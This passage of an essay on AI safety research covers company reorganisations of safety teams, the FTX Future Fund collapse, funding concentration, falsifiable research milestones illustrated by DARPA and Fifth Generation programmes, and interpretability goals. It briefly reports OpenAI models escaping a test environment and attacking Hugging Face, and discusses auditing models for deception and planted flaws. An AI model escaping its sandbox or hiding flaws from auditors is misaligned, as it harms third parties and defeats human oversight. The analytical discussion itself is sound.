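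Unlike a tunnel, researchers can move elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, within two weeks to lead a team working on much the same problems, and Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. The closure therefore probably hurt OpenAI more than it hurt alignment research as a whole.

### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The remaining members moved to other teams. The team had advised the company on whether OpenAI and the wider world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Brundage said when he left that neither was ready, and that no other leading developer was either. Closing the team removed a source of internal criticism, but it did not end an alignment agenda, because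 the team's work was advice on policy and preparation.

The Mission Alignment team is an even more doubtful example. Altman announced it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description that sounds much more like alignment research, about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But a different wording of Ropek's TechCrunch report, quoted by Ftrain, says that the team existed to communicate the mission to the public and to employees. If that was the team's main work, disbanding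 it is weak evidence about OpenAI's support for technical research.

The changes of July 2026 affected far more of the company's safety work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that Heidecke had been responsible for model alignment as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, and that OpenAI had already put safety under a research lead once in the previous two years.

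Within weeks, the Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to one of those teams. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the risk. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment only weeks earlier and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety.

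Despite the headlines, both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for the different risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin concluded that no single team could see the whole picture any longer, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain can. Whether three groups under one manager still count as a "team" is partly a matter of definition. It matters more in practice whether anyone below Jain has the job of comparing the risks and noticing how they combine, and OpenAI's statement doesn't make that clear. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

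In October OpenAI also fired three safety researchers. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The three had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and they warned that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders cannot judge the alleged violations. The warning matters because, once safety staff work under research managers, their willingness to object is one of the main things that could make the arrangement work.

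### Google's responsibility team

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. *Building for our AI future*, a memo to staff from chief executive Sundar Pichai, said the teams would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, out of the laboratory and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility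 team* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the model builders were doing. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

Staff had raised a similar worry about RESIN, an earlier group that reviewed products for ethical problems and moved into the compliance unit of the same division in 2022. Google spoke of "more centralized governance", but some members feared that they would end up protecting the company more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The 2026 move also came while DeepMind as a whole was losing independence. Three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was partly absorbing the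 laboratory into the rest of the company after Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and nobody replaced him.

The team mostly tests models and studies their effects, and DeepMind kept its research groups, so it would be wrong to call this a withdrawal from alignment research. Google justified the first move by closeness to the people who build models, and the second by closeness to other responsibility staff, although the second move took the team further from the builders. The case is more useful for showing the weakness of the companies' general argument, because almost any reorganisation brings a team closer to some colleagues.

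### Integration or withdrawal

The argument for integrating safety researchers with the people who train models is still serious. A separate safety team can write excellent papers that nobody building the next model reads. Researchers who work beside those building it hear about problems earlier and can change a design while that is still easy. Axios reported that Google and Meta made similar arguments for spreading safety staff through the company. Critics preferred a dedicated team because they thought it was the surest way to get safety work resources and a voice in decisions.

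Superalignment is a difficult case both for those who favour separate safety teams and for those who favour integration. It was a dedicated team with a public pledge behind it and still couldn't get its compute, which suggests that a separate team also needs someone powerful to speak for it. But if OpenAI closed the team to integrate its work, we would expect most of its researchers to have carried on under new managers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and was counting from outside, but he also said that some of those who remained were doing similar projects on other teams. So there was some integration, for perhaps half of the people.

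Tracking the work itself would give better evidence. A company could publish how much compute it used for each long-term research question before and after a reorganisation. Total compute for "safety" would not be enough, because it can rise even as the company moves all of it from future systems to the next product. The company could also say who is now responsible for the old team's goal and whether the deadline still stands. For OpenAI, that would mean naming the person responsible for solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027.

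The companies also claim that integration gives safety researchers more influence over decisions. The evidence would be launches that a company delayed or changed because of their findings, and how early they could examine a new model. At Google, it would be most informative to know whether the people who test for weapons risks see models as early in global affairs as they did at DeepMind. The staff's fears were justified if the testers see models later or need permission they did not need before. Which division employs them matters much less if they have the same early access and can still stop a launch.

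Without such figures, outsiders must rely on weaker signs. Unfilled requests for compute and a wave of resignations suggest that a sponsor is withdrawing, and Superalignment had both. The evidence on Preparedness and on Google's team is too limited and too recent to show whether their sponsors have withdrawn.

### The FTX Future Fund

A company that loses interest in a research agenda usually survives and can pay salaries while people find other work. But in November 2022, many alignment researchers outside the companies suddenly lost a sponsor.

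The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and other FTX executives. Its staff wanted to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and safe AI development was one of their main interests. They planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. They moved unusually fast, partly by letting more than 100 outside "regrantors" choose recipients. They had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June, and about $160 million worth by September.

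FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company no longer had. The Future Fund's staff had just resigned, warning in a joint statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five who signed the statement, later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Some grantees had received all their money, some had received part of it, and others had only a promise, though they may already have hired people or left a job because of it. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder in the field, invited those affected to apply for help. But just when grantees most needed a new sponsor, it paused most of its new commitments to work on the long-term future. The other sponsor's collapse had left much less money for the same number of projects, and Open Philanthropy needed to decide how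 much more selective to be. A fall in technology shares that year had also shrunk the fortune behind Open Philanthropy.

Grantees that FTX had already paid might also have to return the money, so a careful grantee had reason not to spend it. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company try to recover certain payments it made before the collapse, so that creditors share the loss more fairly. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theoretical alignment, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's new managers sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that housed several related projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

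The Future Fund's grantees lost their support because of fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange. The quality of their research played no part, and meeting milestones would not have helped them. The collider's opponents, by contrast, had to argue that the project was poor value.

### How concentrated the outside funding is

The surviving funders did not become much more varied over the next two years. In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures gives most of its money on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The estimate covers policy work as well as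 alignment research, and excludes funding from governments and companies.

If one funder supplies a fraction *s* of a field's money and then leaves, the others must raise their giving by *s*/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap. If the largest funder supplied a fifth, the others need to give 25 per cent more, which they might manage. If it supplied half, they must give twice as much as before, and if it supplied 60 per cent, two and a half times as much, but the events of 2022 suggest that they may give less instead.

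Good Ventures still funds the field but has become more selective. Todd listed several kinds of work that it had recently stopped funding, including research on whether AI systems could be conscious, many right-leaning think tanks, and the community around LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and argue. A donor can have good reasons for such decisions, such as not wanting to answer for everything a grantee says. They are still a severe problem for the grantees, because Good Ventures provides most of the money in the field.

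Newer money has come from governments and AI companies. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute runs, had about £27 million (roughly $36 million) for outside researchers by February 2026, and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Open Philanthropy had planned to spend slightly more than that, about $40 million, on a single call for technical safety research in early 2025. OpenAI provided about £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's fund, or a fifth. Researchers who take the project's money depend less on Good Ventures but a little more on OpenAI, whose models they may need to criticise.

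## When milestones cannot show failure: three computing programmes

OpenAI's pledge of compute was worded too loosely for anyone to check, and research goals often are too. A programme can then report progress every year without getting much closer to its goal, and its sponsors have no good way to tell. Three computing programmes from the 1970s to the 1990s show that the wording of a target matters a great deal, but that even a well-worded target can give little protection.

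### The four parts of a falsifiable milestone

A falsifiable milestone has a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge, so that people outside the programme can see if it fails. Suppose the ministry that paid for the winter battery had set the milestone "substantial progress towards long-term storage by the end of year four". Almost no result could show that the programme had missed it. The chemists could claim success if they had doubled the battery's capacity, or if they had only found out why the last design leaked.

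A testable version might read: "By 30 June of year four, a 10-kilowatt-hour battery at the test plant will return at least 70 per cent of its charge after standing for 180 days. The national standards laboratory will run the test and publish the result." If the milestone didn't specify the share of charge returned as the measure, the chemists could report capacity whenever storage time was disappointing. Without the 70 per cent threshold, any improvement would count as success. Without a date, the team could call any failure a delay, and without an outside judge it could dismiss a bad run by blaming a faulty seal.

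Even this milestone leaves something out. It doesn't mention cost, so a battery could pass at a price nobody would pay.

### Lakatos on progress and decline

A missed milestone does not prove that the idea behind a programme is wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on a similar problem in science, where researchers often keep a theory after it has failed a test and are sometimes right to do so.

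Lakatos also spoke of "research programmes", but he meant families of theories, not funded projects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the theories in such a family share a "hard core" of central claims. A "protective belt" of further assumptions surrounds the core, and researchers change these assumptions when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, astronomers look for another body that might be pulling on it rather than immediately give up Newton's laws.

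In a progressive programme, each new version of the theory predicts something its rivals do not, and some predictions come true. Newton's theory allowed Edmond Halley to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. A programme is degenerating if new versions of its theory predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. One of Lakatos's examples was Marxism, whose defenders explained each failed forecast after the event.

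The distinction is useful for funded research too. Every team changes its methods after a setback. A sponsor can ask whether the change led to a new prediction that came true, or only to an explanation of why the last target hadn't mattered.

But Lakatos never said when scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, because he thought one could always recover. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* notes that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this "anarchism in disguise". Astronomy shows why Lakatos was reluctant to set a deadline. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments. A sponsor who had given the Copernicans fifty years to find it would have stopped a programme that was right.

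Sponsors have an easier question to answer than philosophers. A ministry only has to decide whether another year of work on an idea is a better use of money than the alternatives, not whether the idea has failed for good. It can reasonably set a date for that decision even if the idea might recover later.

### A target that researchers met: speech understanding

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, known as ARPA until 1972) pays for high-risk research for the US military. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme to build computers that could understand connected speech, meaning ordinary sentences without pauses between the words. Almost nobody had experience with such systems. The group still wrote down what one should be able to do, as Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, recalls. It had to:

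- accept connected speech from many speakers;
- use a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a limited task and a restricted grammar;
- misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences;
- need no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech;
- work within five years.

Several groups competed, including one at the consultancy Bolt Beranek and Newman. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of throwaway systems to learn from each before designing the next.

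The group demonstrated the most successful of them, Harpy, in September 1976. Its builders had put every sentence it would accept, with the possible pronunciations, into a single network in advance. When someone spoke, Harpy compared the sounds with the paths through this network. At each step it kept only the best path and a few close alternatives, so it never had to backtrack. On a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, it misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences and needed about a tenth of the computing that the specification allowed.

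Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that had come true on time and within budget. He was describing his own group's work, but the steering committee also considered that the programme had shown speech understanding to be feasible. The committee's report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91 per cent. The two figures are compatible, since a program can get a word wrong and still understand the request.

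Harpy's "many speakers" were five people, and it relied on sound patterns prepared for each. Reddy also admitted that the design would not extend easily to a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words or to a more complex grammar, though he thought the problem was solvable.

DARPA cut its support anyway. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later DARPA programme, that George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, drastically reduced funding for speech research "when it failed to achieve its benchmarks". They don't name the benchmarks, and their account is hard to reconcile with Harpy's results. Heilmeier may have decided before September 1976, or may have been thinking of the other systems. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, Harpy's sister system at Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16 per cent of sentences, which was over the limit. In a later paper, *The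 Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report that it interpreted 90 per cent correctly. On the published figures, though, Reddy is right that at least one system met the target.

A more likely explanation is that DARPA's priorities had changed. In 1970 Congress had barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military use. It repealed the rule a year later, but the pressure remained, and Heilmeier shared the attitude behind it. He asked anyone seeking money six questions, including "What would be the measure of success?" and "How will I know you are making progress?" These were good questions, but they made Heilmeier the judge, and he wanted results that the armed forces could use soon. Harpy showed that speech understanding was feasible, but only with a few speakers and a small set of permitted sentences. The 1971 specification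 set targets for the researchers but did not commit DARPA to anything if they met them.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). The engineers came mostly from Japanese computer companies and worked at a new central institute, ICOT.

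They wanted to build computers that reasoned with knowledge instead of mainly calculating with numbers. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Because drawing many inferences takes a lot of computation, they designed special "inference machines", first with one processor and later with many working in parallel.

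The public heard a more exciting version, in which Japan was about to build intelligent computers and overtake the United States. The fear this caused helped American researchers get money. Roland and Shiman describe the Japanese project as both a threat to these researchers and a way to get more government funding.

ICOT did fairly well by its own technical standards. It built both kinds of machine and wrote a large amount of software for them. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who evaluated the project as it was ending, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software, and for its gains in parallel processing. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he complained that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. He wrote that an economist would have to call the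 project a total failure, because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He thought this was the wrong standard for basic research, whose benefits might take many more years to appear.

Bibel had a point, but he was choosing between standards in the project's tenth year, which would have been unnecessary if the sponsor and the researchers had agreed on one in 1982. The project had also benefited from the money and attention its vision attracted, which makes it hard to justify disowning that vision afterwards.

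The judges were not very independent either. Ehud Shapiro, another invited evaluator, described the final evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to extend ICOT's life (Shapiro, 1992). He did not think they had coordinated their talks, but specialists in logic programming had obvious reasons to want the largest logic programming project in the world to continue.

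Meanwhile ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that they overtook the special machines. A general-purpose workstation cost less, ran logic programs well enough for most users and could also do everything else. American researchers made a similar mistake. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA bought them computers specially designed for the AI language LISP just as the field was turning to workstations. Dependence on special hardware also cut ICOT off from outside criticism. As another evaluator pointed out in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, most of ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, so researchers elsewhere could not easily try it. ICOT gave some machines away, but the recipients made little effective use of them.

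A target such as "build a parallel inference machine" cannot reveal this kind of failure, because engineers can meet it no matter how fast other computers become. A better measure would have been the machine's speed per yen on an agreed set of logic programs, compared with that of the best commercial computer on sale that year. Lakatos's test has the same advantage, because he counted a prediction as new only if rival theories did not also make it.

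MITI extended the project by a year, closed it in March 1993 and released the software to the public. The project's main benefit may have been training, which nobody had made a target. Thayer Watkins, drawing on a June 1992 New York Times article that called the project Japan's "Lost Generation", says it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, which would be a respectable result.

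### Strategic Computing

DARPA responded to the Fifth Generation with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. It cost $1,000,417,775.68, a figure Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. DARPA had commissioned the history he wrote with Shiman, then withdrew the funding. A DARPA office director had reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash, and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. The historians never got full access to the records, but they interviewed many participants and found many of the missing documents in former employees' attics and garages.

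The two men who shaped the programme disagreed about what it was. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, new computer designs and AI software, and expected useful applications to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay only for military products with deadlines. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had another computer scientist, Lynn Conway, rewrite Kahn's plan. Kahn then agreed to collect milestones from experts around the country, on condition that no author's name appeared on the document.

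DARPA's finished plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". It included both Kahn's diagram, a pyramid of technologies with machine intelligence at the top, and a time line of the kind Cooper wanted. Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible, but together they were good for raising money, because researchers could embrace the pyramid and Congress could look at the time line and "see what it wanted to see". Issues in Science and Technology's review of the history, *Computer technology*, notes that the plan also had one application for each military service. The Army would get robotic vehicles, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots and the Navy software for managing battles.

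The plan set numerical targets. The Army's vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour and report on what it found. It would need software that applied 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. DARPA was therefore scheduling a vehicle around components that nobody had invented. The plan also included a disclaimer that its timelines were not a rigid schedule.

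The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle and had to demonstrate it about twice a year. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive up to a quarter of the way without vision, and it steered by vision for 870 metres. The demonstration was a success, and DARPA said the vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

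Vision then proved much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, road repairs, dirt from other vehicles and the low autumn sun all confused the system. The next demonstration was always a few months away, so the engineers concentrated on what it required. One of their programs assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a car park. University researchers, who were supposed to try their ideas on the vehicle, could hardly get access to it.

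In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour on its test road, four more than required, and steered around plastic dustbins. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the programme. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers' efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". His university was developing its own vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but DARPA seems to have agreed with him. It quietly dropped the milestones, ended development and cancelled the programme the following April. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. The first phase had cost more than $13 million.

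The rest of the initiative had mixed results. Carnegie Mellon again had a system that recognised 1,000 words of connected speech, and this one worked for any speaker. Software for the Pacific Fleet cut the staff's planning work from 15 hours to 90 minutes. But the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised depended on general-purpose vision and a general-purpose "expert system", a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and researchers produced neither. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that they would not achieve machine intelligence. They moved the effort towards very fast computers for scientific problems, where they were making progress. When the initiative ended on 30 June 1993, "only the accountants noticed", according to Roland and Shiman.

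They blame much of the failure on the inability to connect the parts. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of their book, suggests more simply that it was too early for many of the goals. The two explanations overlap, because a vehicle can't be connected to a vision system that doesn't exist.

### From a vague goal to lost trust

The table applies the four-part test to the main targets.

| Target | Measure | Threshold | Date | Judge |
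|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech understanding (1971) | Sentences misunderstood in a 1,000-word task | Under 10% | 1976 | The programme's steering committee |
| Fifth Generation's public vision | None agreed | None | About 1992 | Invited specialists, then MITI |
| Strategic Computing's "machine intelligence" | None for the goal as a whole | None | 1993 | DARPA |
| Robotic vehicle (1987) | Average speed on a test road | 10 km/h | November 1987 | DARPA |

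A vague goal helps at the start because people who want different things can all support it. The goal of "machine intelligence" attracted chip designers, AI researchers, three armed services and members of Congress worried about Japan, and a precise goal would have lost some of them.

Managers of a programme with no agreed measure of success can still report activity at reviews. Strategic Computing had 92 projects at 60 institutions by the end of 1985, and 153 projects at 91 institutions two years later. These figures show little more than that DARPA was spending the money. If the original goal later looks out of reach, managers can reinterpret it without admitting failure. Bibel separated the Fifth Generation's targets from its vision, and DARPA replaced the goal of machine intelligence with fast computing.

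Vague reviews are dangerous for trust because a good one is only weak evidence that a programme is healthy. Suppose a sponsor thinks a programme is equally likely to be healthy or failing. A healthy programme gets a good review 95 per cent of the time, and a failing one 90 per cent of the time. After five good reviews in a row, if each is independent of the others, the sponsor should be only 57 per cent confident that the programme is healthy. Now suppose there is a falsifiable milestone that 80 per cent of healthy programmes would pass, but only 30 per cent of failing ones. A single pass should raise the sponsor's confidence from 50 to 73 per cent, and a miss should lower it to 22 per cent.

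Five years of praise are therefore weaker evidence than one pass on a milestone that the programme could have failed. A sponsor who takes the praise at face value will be much more than 57 per cent confident, and that confidence can collapse all at once when bad news comes from elsewhere, such as a newspaper or a new director.

It is doubtful that vague milestones caused a sudden loss of trust in these two programmes. MITI paid for the full ten years of the Fifth Generation and one more, then started another computing programme. Congress never demanded an explanation for Strategic Computing, although its own auditors noticed in 1993 that DARPA had changed the goal. The nearest thing to a sudden loss of trust came in late 1987, when Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought that nobody could plan a technology as complex as machine intelligence, and he stopped funding expert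 systems because they showed so little promise. Vague milestones can leave a sponsor open to a shock, but the more common result in these two programmes was that the goal disappeared and nobody had to account for it.

The speech programme suggests that clear milestones are not enough to keep a coalition together. Its target had all four parts and at least one system met it, but DARPA still cut the funding. The robotic vehicle also met its targets and lost its sponsor within six months. In both cases, meeting the target showed what the system could do but could not make the sponsor want it. The Navy's planning software did better because the fleet's own staff tested each version and came to rely on it, so the programme had users who would have complained if it had stopped.

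A falsifiable milestone mainly protects the sponsor, who finds out sooner when money is being wasted. It also helps researchers, who can show after a cancellation that they did what they had promised. Reddy could still make that case for Harpy, while the Fifth Generation's defenders had to argue about which standard to judge it by.

### The case for loose milestones

Kahn resisted Cooper's time lines because he believed that researchers cannot know in advance which line of work will succeed, so a manager who fixes the goal early will waste money forcing the work towards it. Roland and Shiman largely take his side. They argue that engineers can plan a spacecraft because its components exist or are within reach, whereas researchers still have to invent theirs. DARPA had also achieved its greatest success in computing, the ARPANET, without a military target. Its managers built this forerunner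 of the internet because they thought that connecting computers made technical sense, and the armed services became interested only once it was working.

Rigid targets can also reward narrow demonstrations, and the Army's robotic vehicle is the clearest example. Carnegie Mellon's rival vehicle, the Navlab, first drove at ten centimetres a second and had no public demonstrations to prepare for. The university kept improving it after DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle, and by the 1990s a successor had reached 62 miles an hour on a highway.

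Harpy seems to be another example. Hearsay-II was more ambitious, because its designers wanted it to cope with sentences that did not fit a fixed grammar. Harpy did better on the test partly because it accepted only sentences that its builders had listed in advance. But in this case the narrow system shaped later work. For decades afterwards, speech recognition relied heavily on Harpy's search method and on the statistical models that Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon system, had introduced. The target may have helped, because researchers had to compare their designs on the same task and drop the ones that did worse.

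The main difference between the two cases is probably what their milestones measured. The speech specification covered vocabulary, errors and computing together, so it was hard to do well on one by giving up the others. The vehicle's demonstrations rewarded speed on one road. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they choose targets for interpretability, because a method can score well on a convenient test and still explain little about the model.

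A sponsor can also set stricter terms for larger grants. Stephen Squires, who managed computer design for Strategic Computing, gave small sums to promising ideas on fairly easy terms. He gave larger sums only to projects that had worked at a small scale and looked able to grow, an approach close to what funders now call a stage gate. Mistakes waste little money at the beginning, when researchers know least about what they will find. By the time a programme costs tens of millions a year, researchers should know enough to say what result would count against it.

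Unpredictability is a weaker defence of what DARPA did at the end. If research is unpredictable, DARPA's managers were right to change direction when vision and expert systems disappointed them, but they could have announced the change and said what had gone wrong. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that about 85 per cent of DARPA's projects fail, so one more failure need not have been a disgrace. The two historians thought Strategic Computing had probably used its money as well as most government research does, but they still wanted Congress to require a post-mortem for any programme of that size.

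## Milestones and changes of goal in AI interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally wanted a complete account of how a neural network works. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". Being able to do this would be very useful for alignment, because a model that is trying to deceive people is unlikely to admit it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares questioning such a model with asking people whether they are terrorists (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic made interpretability central to its research when it started.

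Many organisations were interested in mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profits, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Less than two years later, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete account of how models work as their main goal, although nobody had shown that it was impossible.

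### Splitting an activation into features

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In a simplified picture, each number is the output of one neuron, a small computing unit. Before 2020, researchers found neurons in image models that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car wheel. Anthropic's researchers later found that most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. They explained this by superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts.

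A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of "features", each a fixed pattern across the neurons, and rewrites every activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the autoencoder has learned four features. Their patterns are (1, 0, 1) for "Texas", (0, 1, 1) for "city", (1, 1, 0) for "capital" and (1, −1, −1) for "music". The model reads a sentence about Dallas, and the three neurons produce 2.1, 1.0 and 2.9. The third number alone is ambiguous, because both "Texas" and "city" raise it. But two features together account for nearly everything:

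| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" at strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "City" at strength 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Actual activation | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The sum is wrong by 0.1 on two of the neurons. The autoencoder could remove the error with 2.0 of "Texas", 0.9 of "city" and 0.1 of "capital", but training also penalises it for using more features. If the penalty is 0.05 per feature, the total loss is 0.12 for the first description (a squared error of 0.02, plus 0.10 for two features) and 0.15 for the exact one. Training therefore favours the simpler description, despite its small error.

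Real autoencoders are much larger. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. Researchers could also strengthen a feature, and when they did this with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

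Researchers then traced how features act on one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". They call such a chain a circuit. They hoped to list the features, trace the circuits and eventually account for the whole network. The leftover error matters a great deal for this plan, because an auditor who wants to rule out deception can't ignore the unexplained part of the activation.

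### The goal for 2027

Amodei announced that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Of the four parts a falsifiable milestone needs, this goal has only a date, and the date is ambiguous because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Amodei named no judge and didn't say how often a method must succeed to count as reliable.

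The measure, "most model problems", is harder to fix because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Auditors who find 40 may have found 80 per cent of them or 4 per cent.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and a similar method would help a little in estimating how many problems a model has. Suppose two teams search the model independently. One finds 30 problems, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 40 per cent of the first team's problems. If it also found 40 per cent of all the problems, there are about 50, and the two teams together have found 38 of them, or 76 per cent. But that percentage is too high if some problems are hard for everyone to find, as they would be if the model was hiding them.

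Researchers could also plant the problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams had to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. A falsifiable version of the 2027 goal could build on this: "By 31 December 2027, outside auditors with interpretability tools will find at least 80 of 100 planted problems, with no more than ten false alarms, and auditors without the tools will find fewer than 60." The last condition is needed because ordinary testing might otherwise explain the result.

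Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035) interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". This forecast is compatible with the 2027 goal if that goal is easier, but the two are worded so similarly that it's hard to say what would meet the 2027 goal without also fulfilling the longer forecast. If no such tool exists in 2029, critics can say the 2027 goal was missed, even though the longer forecast runs until 2035.

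The goal was one sentence in an essay urging other people to join the field, and a vague ambition may be enough for recruiting. Anthropic set a stricter goal in 2026 for an internal search for ways round its safeguards (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

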